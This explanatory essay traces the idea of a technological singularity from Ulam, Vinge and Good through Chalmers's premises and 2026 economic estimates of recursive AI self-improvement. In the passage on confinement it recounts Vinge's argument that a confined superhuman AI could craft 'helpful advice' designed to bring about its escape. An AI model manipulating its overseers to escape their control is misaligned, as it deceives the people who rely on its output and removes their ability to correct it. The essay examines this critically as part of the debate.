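# Could a technology change the human species' place in the world, and why are such claims dismissed as science fiction?

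## What a species-level transition would be

A species-level transition changes which kind of being shapes the Earth's future, or whether humans survive, and not only how humans live. The emergence of humans was one such transition. In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, told a NASA symposium that technology was about to bring another. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called the coming change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He expected it to come from the creation of minds more intelligent than any human's, and he saw four ways to create them: artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work for which people need thought; large computer networks together with their users; links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as one superhuman mind; and biological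 improvement of the human intellect. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but this reason is weakened by their shared dependence on better computer hardware. Three rely on it directly, and Vinge's 2003 notes, in the 2013 reprint of *Technological Singularity*, add that the biological route relies on it indirectly, so a stall in hardware would have slowed all four.

The idea is older than Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) described it in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who was a founder of game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as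 1/x does at x = 0. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, not a quotation from von Neumann, and Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written his first draft "in haste".

Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman machines. Von Neumann's published writing fits that reading. *Fortune*'s editors describe the concerns behind *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) as the atomic bomb and climate change. In a passage that the Institute for Advanced Study reprints in *Of Historical Note*, he observed that even smaller technological changes "profoundly transform political and social relationships". Ulam's recollection is good evidence that serious scientists of the 1950s discussed a break in human history, but not that they expected AI to cause it.

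### What the emergence of humans changed

Vinge based his comparison on how quickly animals and humans can solve problems. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but mostly no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation by whether its bearers live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones, which Vinge reckoned lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he wrote that early humans could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he offered a second precedent, the Cambrian explosion of about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared over some millions of years. Both precedents convey the size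 of the change he had in mind, but they don't make it more likely to happen.

Mammal biomass is one measure of what the earlier event did. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the carbon in every major group of living things. Livestock hold about 0.1 gigatons, roughly 60% of the mammal total, while humans hold 0.06 (36%) and all wild mammals together hold 0.007 (4%). Wild land mammals held around 0.02 gigatons before the extinctions of large animals from about 50,000 to 3,000 years ago, and they now hold about 0.003. The total mass of mammals has meanwhile grown about fourfold, and nearly all of the gain is people and their livestock.

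The pre-human figures are uncertain. Bar-On and colleagues warned that such values are very hard to estimate, and the critique *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that news media and campaigners have largely ignored the warning. The direction of the change is better established because genetic evidence also supports it. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the population histories of 139 surviving species of large animals from their genomes and found declines in 91% of them. It estimates that the total biomass of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years, and it found that the spread of humans explained the pattern better than climate did.

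A species' total weight doesn't show how much control it has. Termites weigh about as much as humanity, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill, but neither is expected to determine the planet's future. Better evidence of human control is that the number of cows, and to a large extent the number of wild mammals, now depends on what people choose to do. Much of the shift in weight also came long after humans appeared, with industry and modern farming. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals in the 1850s still weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. The rise of humans therefore supports Vinge's claim about magnitude much better than it supports his suggestion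 that the next change might come "in the blink of an eye".

### How it differs from a large invention

Electricity changed factories, homes, hospitals and the length of the working day, but it was not a species-level event, most clearly because people still made the decisions. They chose where to build power stations and what to run from them, and anyone who disliked the choice could argue with other people. After the event Vinge described, the most capable decision-makers would no longer be human. He distinguished it from the development of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution on that basis: "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". Vinge took the mechanism from I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. But he rejected the idea that such a machine would remain a tool, writing that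 it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Speed is another, less certain difference. Electrification took decades, which gave people time to learn from fires and accidents. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought a hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for and a soft one much more open to planning and experiment. Speed is not part of the definition, since both kinds end with something other than humans in charge, but it determines how many chances people get to correct a mistake.

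A species-level transition would also be hard or impossible to reverse. A country can close its power stations, at great cost, and reopen them later, but nobody can reverse an extinction, and people who had lost control to more capable minds could regain it only if those minds agreed or made a mistake. Vinge doubted that governments could stop even before such a transition because, he argued, every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". He presented this as a general truth about competition and gave no examples of states that had tried and failed to hold a technology back.

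The definition can also be used to classify harder cases. Technical progress without superhuman minds would bring what Vinge calls a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which would be a large change but not a species-level one. A nuclear war that killed everyone would qualify on survival alone, without any new kind of being. Gradual self-enhancement would also qualify if people ended up no longer recognisably human, even if everyone had wanted it, because a species-level event need not be a disaster.

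Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that thinks in better ways. He suspected that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would never arrive at a human insight. Molecular manufacturing, which Eric Drexler set out in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, is a proposed way to build objects by placing molecules exactly, using machines that could also copy themselves. It belongs with superintelligence because self-copying machines could multiply the power to build or destroy without a matching increase in human workers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers only bad outcomes, including those with causes unrelated to technology,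 such as an asteroid.

### Whether the claim is true, and how people receive it

In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) summarized his position in two claims. He wrote that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any past advance. Whether these claims are true depends on computers, brains and economies, while people's responses to them depend on habits of judgment, newspapers and films, and whom they trust. A poll therefore cannot show that superintelligence is possible. Nor would a proof that it is possible explain why a reader in 1993 dismissed the idea, perhaps for sound reasons given what anyone knew then.

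Von Neumann's record shows that a warning can be wrong even if people dismiss it for a bad reason. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics before the Second World War and the fighting during it were "amazingly correct". After the war, he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. He was wrong, so even a listener who dismissed his warning out of complacency would have been right.

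People's reactions to a claim are some evidence about it when those who object have studied the subject and give their reasons. The economist Robin Hanson tried to collect such objections by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Such an exercise is useful for the arguments it collects. We can infer little from the silence of the other 21, who may have found the idea absurd or been too busy to reply.

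Vinge also predicted how the idea would be received. In 1993 he wrote that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for a while yet, and that the idea would then gain prominence until it became commonplace. Polls now find widespread worry about AI, which fits this prediction. But an idea can become commonplace without being correct, so the success of this prediction lends little support to his other one.

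### Four grounds for dismissal

People who set such a claim aside usually give one of four reasons, and Vinge met a version of each:

- The thing is impossible. Roger Penrose and John Searle argued against the prospect of a machine with a mind.
- It is far off. The writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.
- It can be controlled. Drexler held that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely.
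- Those who warn are insincere. Journalists asked whether the whole idea was a religious apocalypse in disguise, a "Rapture of the Nerds".

On impossibility, Vinge granted that Penrose or Searle might be right. He also reported a 1992 workshop where a minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another minority suspected a gap of up to ten billion. He later decided that the best objection concerned software, because engineers might get all the hardware they needed and never learn to organise it. He expressed this as a half-joking law that software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness, or E = k log H. If H doubles at regular intervals, log H rises by the same amount each time, so E climbs in a straight line. A thousandfold improvement in hardware, about ten doublings, would produce ten equal gains in software effectiveness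 and no runaway. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejected the story outright, and the heading over his article *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann 2008) describes it as "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

A person can object that the event is far off and still accept that it will come; the objection bears only on what to do this year. People who hope to control the machines concede even more. In the symposium text of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that Drexler agreed superhuman machines would arrive soon and would threaten the human status quo. They disagreed about whether such machines could be confined. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being prisoners of masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters is then nearly two years for the prisoner, which is enough time to devise "helpful advice" whose side effect is the prisoner's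 escape. The argument establishes that the prisoner would have time to plan, but not that it would have a way to act on the plan. A machine cannot advise anyone if nobody reads its output, but then it is also useless to its owners. The argument is therefore stronger the more the owners rely on that output.

The charge of insincerity concerns the speaker. A mild form is the "Rapture of the Nerds" question, which expresses a suspicion that people believe the claim on faith rather than evidence. A harsher form would be that a company director warns about a product to make it sound powerful. Vinge replied that religious analogies come up everywhere because the technology touches the deepest questions about mind. That is fair, but a listener may still ask for better evidence when a claim resembles a familiar kind of failed prophecy. Even proof of a bad motive, however, would not settle whether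 the machine can exist, when it might arrive or whether anyone could control it.

### Vinge's dates

Platt's remark led Vinge to make a forecast that others can check. In the body of the 1993 essay, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023 without it happening. To avoid a deadline that keeps moving, he also gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated this range in 2003 and 2010.

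The early limit of Vinge's range held, but this is little evidence of his foresight, since every sceptic would have made the same prediction. By October 2026 no machine had surpassed humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", the standard he used in 2010, and a little over four years of his range remained. Hardware progress did not level off in the early 2000s, which he had named as a sign that the event was not coming. In 2010 he noted that computers had reached petaflops, or a million billion operations a second, and were still on the path that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected. This removed one obstacle but did not solve the problem of software. Vinge's word "surprised" does not give a probability, so a miss at the end of 2030 would count against his timing without showing how badly he had judged it, and people could still dispute whether such minds are possible at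 all.

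## The theoretical argument from machines that improve machines

Designing a computer system is intellectual work, so a system that was good enough at such work could design its successors. The British statistician I. J. Good based his case for superintelligence on this observation. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) said that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. He said that an "explosion" would follow and that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

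The version that later writers cite came six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
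3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The claim about better machines (3) follows from the definition, because a machine that is better than everyone at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines. A real system might excel at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so it would not necessarily be better at machine design. Good thought the difficulty was in building the machine at all. He believed its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of nerve cells store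 meaning and memories. Engineers have since built capable AI without any such theory, by training programs on large amounts of data.

Good overstated his case with the word "unquestionably". If each machine is a better designer than the last, intelligence keeps rising, but the steps could get smaller and smaller and never take it far above the human level. Good gave no reason to rule this out. He also wanted the machine more than most people who now cite him do, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early.

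### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say where it fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated three levels of machine: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he placed at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He then gave each step a name:

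- The equivalence premise: there will be human-level AI before long.
- The extension premise: if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
- The amplification premise: if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so the argument is far more cautious about dates than Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a lasting ban. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to build such systems. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent superhuman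 AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers defended the equivalence premise mainly through brain emulation, a simulation of the brain detailed enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave intelligently. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were broadly sympathetic, found a gap in the argument from evolution. They pointed out that beings who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere it did, even if it evolves almost nowhere. Chalmers accepted that this and other doubts reduced the argument from evolution to a supporting role.

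His extension premise relied on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

The amplification premise is Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first superhuman AI exceeds its maker by some amount, and each system can create another that exceeds it by at least as much. Then enough generations will produce superintelligence. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to only a 5% gain in the next generation,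 then 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point.

Chalmers thought gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He noted that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. That comparison is weak evidence, because Turing could draw on generations of mathematics and engineering and had able colleagues. A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a useful test of the argument by applying it to teaching. If a superteacher is one who surpasses all existing teachers, and training teachers is part of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better. The argument for AI needs evidence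 that designing machines is different from teaching in this respect.

### Which step each critic rejects

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's article and then 26 commentaries on it. In his response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about 15 commentators who endorsed a singularity or leaned towards one, three who were mildly sceptical and about seven who rejected it outright. Only three of those who rejected it dealt with his premises in detail. The table combines the critics among the commentators with the earlier critics Chalmers discussed.

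| Critic | What the critic rejects | Reason | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose | Equivalence | Human thought goes beyond what a computing machine can do | An artificial system could exploit the same physical processes as the brain |
| John Searle, Ned Block | Equivalence | A system could copy human behaviour and still have no mind | Superintelligent behaviour would transform the world either way |
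| Arkady Plotnitsky | Equivalence | The brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce | Centuries should be long enough |
| Igor Aleksander | Equivalence and extension | AI is far from human level, and designing a better mind requires complete self-knowledge | Learning and artificial evolution do not require it |
| Selmer Bringsjord | Equivalence or amplification | A computer cannot create a system of a higher computational class | Mice and Einstein could belong to the same class, so there is room above Einstein too |
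| Drew McDermott | Amplification | Gains may shrink towards a limit, and no method extends forever | More intelligent systems will find new methods |
| Jesse Prinz | The absence of defeaters | Catastrophe will probably come first | The conclusion already allows for this |
| Robin Hanson | The importance of the conclusion | Rising IQ scores and cultural growth would get there anyway | They would take far too long |

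Most of these objections concern whether machines can reach human level. Aleksander, Bringsjord and McDermott also questioned whether improvement could continue beyond that level, but none examined the proportionality thesis. Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that nobody had, because he suspected that his argument depended largely on it. Economists have since put the same question in a form they can try to measure.

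### A model of the feedback

Suppose that the capability of AI software grows as cumulative research effort raised to the power *r*, and that AI does all the research, so that effort per month rises in proportion to capability. Doubling capability then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much cumulative effort as before. With *r* = 0.5, for example, each doubling needs four times the effort of the last. But each doubling also makes the researchers twice as productive, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, which is the same as 2^((1−*r*)/*r*). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

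| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 |

With *r* = 2, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That is physically impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and the practical question is how much capability improves before then. With *r* = 0.5, capability never stops rising, but it rises by only the same amount each year. Diminishing returns of this kind differ from McDermott's limit, which capability could never pass.

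In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an older argument that corresponds to an extreme case of this model. If computer speed doubles every two years and human-level machines take over processor design, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Halving the interval every time requires *r* to be infinitely large, and no estimate comes near that.

More detailed models include several factors that could slow this process. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, has separate terms for the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, for how far software is from its ultimate limits, and for diminishing returns to parallel labour. Those returns diminish because a thousand researchers working for one afternoon get less done than one researcher working for a thousand afternoons. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*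 (2026) includes the delay before a more capable system makes research more productive. If that delay is long, even strong feedback takes effect slowly.

### Published estimates of *r*

The best-known estimates favour an explosion. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research institute Epoch AI (2025) used historical data to estimate *r* in three subfields of AI, and their central values were between 1.2 and 1.9.

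Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI did all AI research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared. The result depends heavily on the starting pace. In the simple model above, with a first doubling of 12 months, a tenfold acceleration takes a little over three years at *r* = 1.9 and about eight years at *r* = 1.2.

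The data behind these figures are poor. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates of both growth rates. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5 times (at small scale) to 3 times for a model's initial training on large amounts of data, and from 3.5 to 10 times for the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, *r* is about 0.4 for a gain of 1.5 times, 1 for a gain of 3 times and about 2.1 for a gain of 10 times. The published estimates therefore allow for anything from a slowdown in progress to an explosion.

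The measure of effort is uncertain too. Researchers outside the companies know that total staff have grown roughly two to three times a year, but not how many of them do research. They also have no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and that spending is changing quickly. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. All the historical figures come from a period when people led the research and the supply of computing power was growing fast, so they may not apply to a period when neither is true.

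These estimates come from a small group of people. Tom Davidson co-wrote both Forethought papers and the one by Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill co-wrote both the Epoch AI estimates and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among separate teams would be, though the overlap doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Computing power and experiments

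AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of products, and the other 90% on experiments and similar work. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the computers it already has. But those researchers would all have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, and running the researchers themselves would leave less computing for experiments.

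How serious this obstacle is depends on whether small experiments show how large systems will behave. In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though it remains possible if researchers can keep learning from small runs. Developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, but some ideas that work at small scale may fail at large scale. Better algorithms also let each experiment run with less computing power, which is one reason Eth and Davidson think the obstacle can be overcome.

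Time and data could also slow the process. A large training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers don't shorten it, although developers can improve an existing model repeatedly between runs. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have found a partial substitute: a model makes many attempts and learns from those a computer can confirm are correct. Biology offers fewer such checks because experiments have to wait for cells to grow.

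A less obvious problem is that AI may improve only some parts of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on people improving the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". To people living through it, a spurt could look like the beginning of an explosion for some time.

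More capable AI systems earn more, and the income pays for more chips and data, so a shortage of computing power need not be permanent. But factories and power stations take years to build, which makes this feedback much slower than feedback through software.

### What developers and economists measured in 2026

The model with *r* assumes that AI does all the research, which it does not. Cunningham and colleagues dropped that assumption and multiplied three quantities: the return to research (*r*), the extra research effort a more capable AI provides, and the extra capability more efficient algorithms provide. Progress accelerates without more people or chips only if the product exceeds 1.

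They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They took the return to research as 1 and the response of capability to efficiency as about 6.5. For the product of all three quantities to exceed 1, each extra point of capability must then make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain per point had been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product roughly 0.6. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seemed to be strengthening.

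This result is uncertain. If *r* is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the same calculation gives about 1.1, above the threshold, provided that both papers measure effort in comparable ways. The 9% also depends on people's own impressions of how much faster they work, which vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported roughly fourfold gains for one of its models.

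The companies' records show much greater use of AI in research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early that year. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

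Neither share measures speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining 74% would raise that figure, while time spent checking its work would lower it. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is compatible with AI doing a large share of the work.

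AI systems perform unevenly on individual research tasks. They have beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem, and an automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. In tests that give people 8 to 40 hours, models generally do better than people at optimisation, such as making a program run faster. They do badly at complex debugging, and GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI staff can complete in hours or days. Debugging often lacks the clear score that optimisation has, so this pattern fits the idea that AI will speed up some parts of research long before others.

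The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that gain from a belief in powerful AI, so the companies' figures need outside confirmation. Chan and colleagues also want such confirmation, and propose that governments consider requiring standardised reports and independent audits.

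### From faster AI research to a species-level event

An intelligence explosion inside a few companies would not by itself change who controls the Earth. But William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in their 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research in general could bring a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. People would then have little time to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions, for example about new weapons or the moral standing of digital minds.

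The claim that better AI research would lead to better research in general needs its own support. Chalmers had already allowed that an ability might improve itself without improving others, as when programming skill soars but skill at solving social problems does not. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which affect the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, particularly where good data are scarce. Chan and colleagues add that even AI with superhuman abilities in general would have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulators. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress could therefore take much longer than the software explosion that started it.

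### The analogy with human evolution

Vinge compared the change he predicted to the emergence of humans. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and this fairly modest difference appears to have given humans power over all other species. If so, a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans might gain similar power over them.

The timing doesn't fit this account well. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of people today, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. For most of that time, humans lived in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and the human population grew most with industrialization, with no matching growth in brain size.

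In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that humans succeed because of accumulated culture. People depend on tools, recipes and customs that developed over many generations and that no one could have invented alone. His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after living partly on nardoo, a fern that the local people knew how to prepare safely. Henrich also describes tests in which small children did about as well as chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and causes, but were far better at learning from others.

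If Henrich is right, Good's argument from a single brilliant machine is somewhat weaker, because a brilliant person without a culture achieves little. Much practical knowledge is also unwritten, so a machine would have to acquire it by working in the world, no faster than real-world events allow. Yet AI systems are unusually well placed to benefit from culture. They learn from a large part of what people have written, and once one system has learned something, its owners can copy it exactly to a million others, while each human child has to start again. Chalmers, replying to commentators who thought AI would lack a body or a culture, said that designers could provide both. Cultural accumulation would then be a second route to rapid progress, which depends on many systems sharing what they learn rather than on the intelligence of any one of them.

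The evolutionary record is not enough to settle which of the two accounts is right. Brains and culture probably grew together, because a larger brain is more useful to an animal that has more to learn from others. Humans are also the only known case, so the record can't be used to estimate how often a species that reaches the human level takes control of its planet.

Biologists have a stricter standard for large changes in the history of life. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight such changes, from the enclosure of the first replicating molecules in compartments to the origin of human societies with language. Two features recur in the transitions they describe. Things that could once reproduce independently can later reproduce only as part of a larger whole, as happened to the free-living bacteria whose descendants became the power-producing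 parts of our cells. The way information passes between generations also changes, as it did with DNA and later with language.

AI arguably qualifies as a change in information, since a trained model stores much of what people have written in a form that computers can copy and act on. It does not meet the condition about reproduction, because people can still have children without AI, and AI systems, which depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, never reproduced independently. That could change if human societies became unable to sustain themselves without AI. But a species-level event need not be a major transition in this sense. The extinction of the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago is not among the eight transitions, though it changed which animals dominated the land.

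## What long-run growth records show

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but economists have estimated how fast the world economy grew in the past. If growth has already jumped to a much faster rate once or twice, another jump is less strange than it sounds. The estimates cover world output, which is the value of everything people produce in a year, and population, which is a fair substitute for output in periods when nearly everyone lived near subsistence. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. People stayed in charge through the Industrial Revolution, so a faster mode would not by itself be a species-level event, but human workers alone could hardly double output every few weeks.

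### How scholars estimate ancient population and output

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became widespread only in the nineteenth. For earlier periods, most economists rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, published with Richard Jones in 1978. They jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled the figures out of the sky."

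Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how McEvedy and Jones estimated past populations. Sometimes they started from the earliest census and went backwards. This works well for England, where historians can estimate births and deaths back to 1541, but not for most other countries. They assumed identical growth rates for places they thought similar, so 35% of countries have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also inferred populations from the kind of economy they believed a country had, which makes their figures a poor guide to how that economy grew. Their estimates for Burma begin in 400 BC, although the earliest evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783.

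To estimate world output, De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied population by income per person, but the income figures he used began in 1820. For the period from 1820 to the Second World War, he found that each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and used it to calculate income from population growth. His output figures before 1820 are therefore based on population and its growth rate, with no independent evidence about output. De Long also added a fourfold increase in output per person since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary.

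The main population series agree closely, but De Long warned that this does not make them correct. McEvedy and Jones deliberately kept their totals close to earlier ones.

### Hanson's three growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had collected comments on Vinge's idea, looked for growth modes in De Long's series. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, replaced the oldest population figures with estimates from genetic evidence, which suggest about 10,000 people two million years ago. He then fitted curves to the resulting 54 data points. The version he preferred has three modes:

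| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson combined the modes with a formula that allows a transition to be sudden or gradual. If the old mode would produce *x* and the new one *y*, total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the transition sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. He found that *a* was 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the transition to industry, which developed alongside farming and improved it.

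If the next growth mode is faster than industry by one of the same two factors, 246 or 144, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) to about 9 or 16 days. Even at 16 days, output would grow more than seven millionfold in a year. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see in much detail how an economy could do this.

He estimated the date by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. This gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

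### Why three modes support so little

Three growth modes give only two speed-ups from which to predict the next. If their logarithms are random draws from the same bell curve, the standard 95% prediction interval for the next speed-up runs from a factor of about 0.5, which would be a slowdown, to about 68,000. The economy's doubling time in the next mode could then be anywhere from 12 years to 49 minutes. The two past factors could be similar by chance, since two draws from a wide distribution can easily land close together.

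Hanson also treated the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years, as a still earlier mode, and this gave him a third factor. Including it narrows the interval to between 3 and 57 days. But this assumes that brain size and economic output belong to the same series, and Hanson conceded that they are not directly comparable. Both intervals also assume there will be a next mode.

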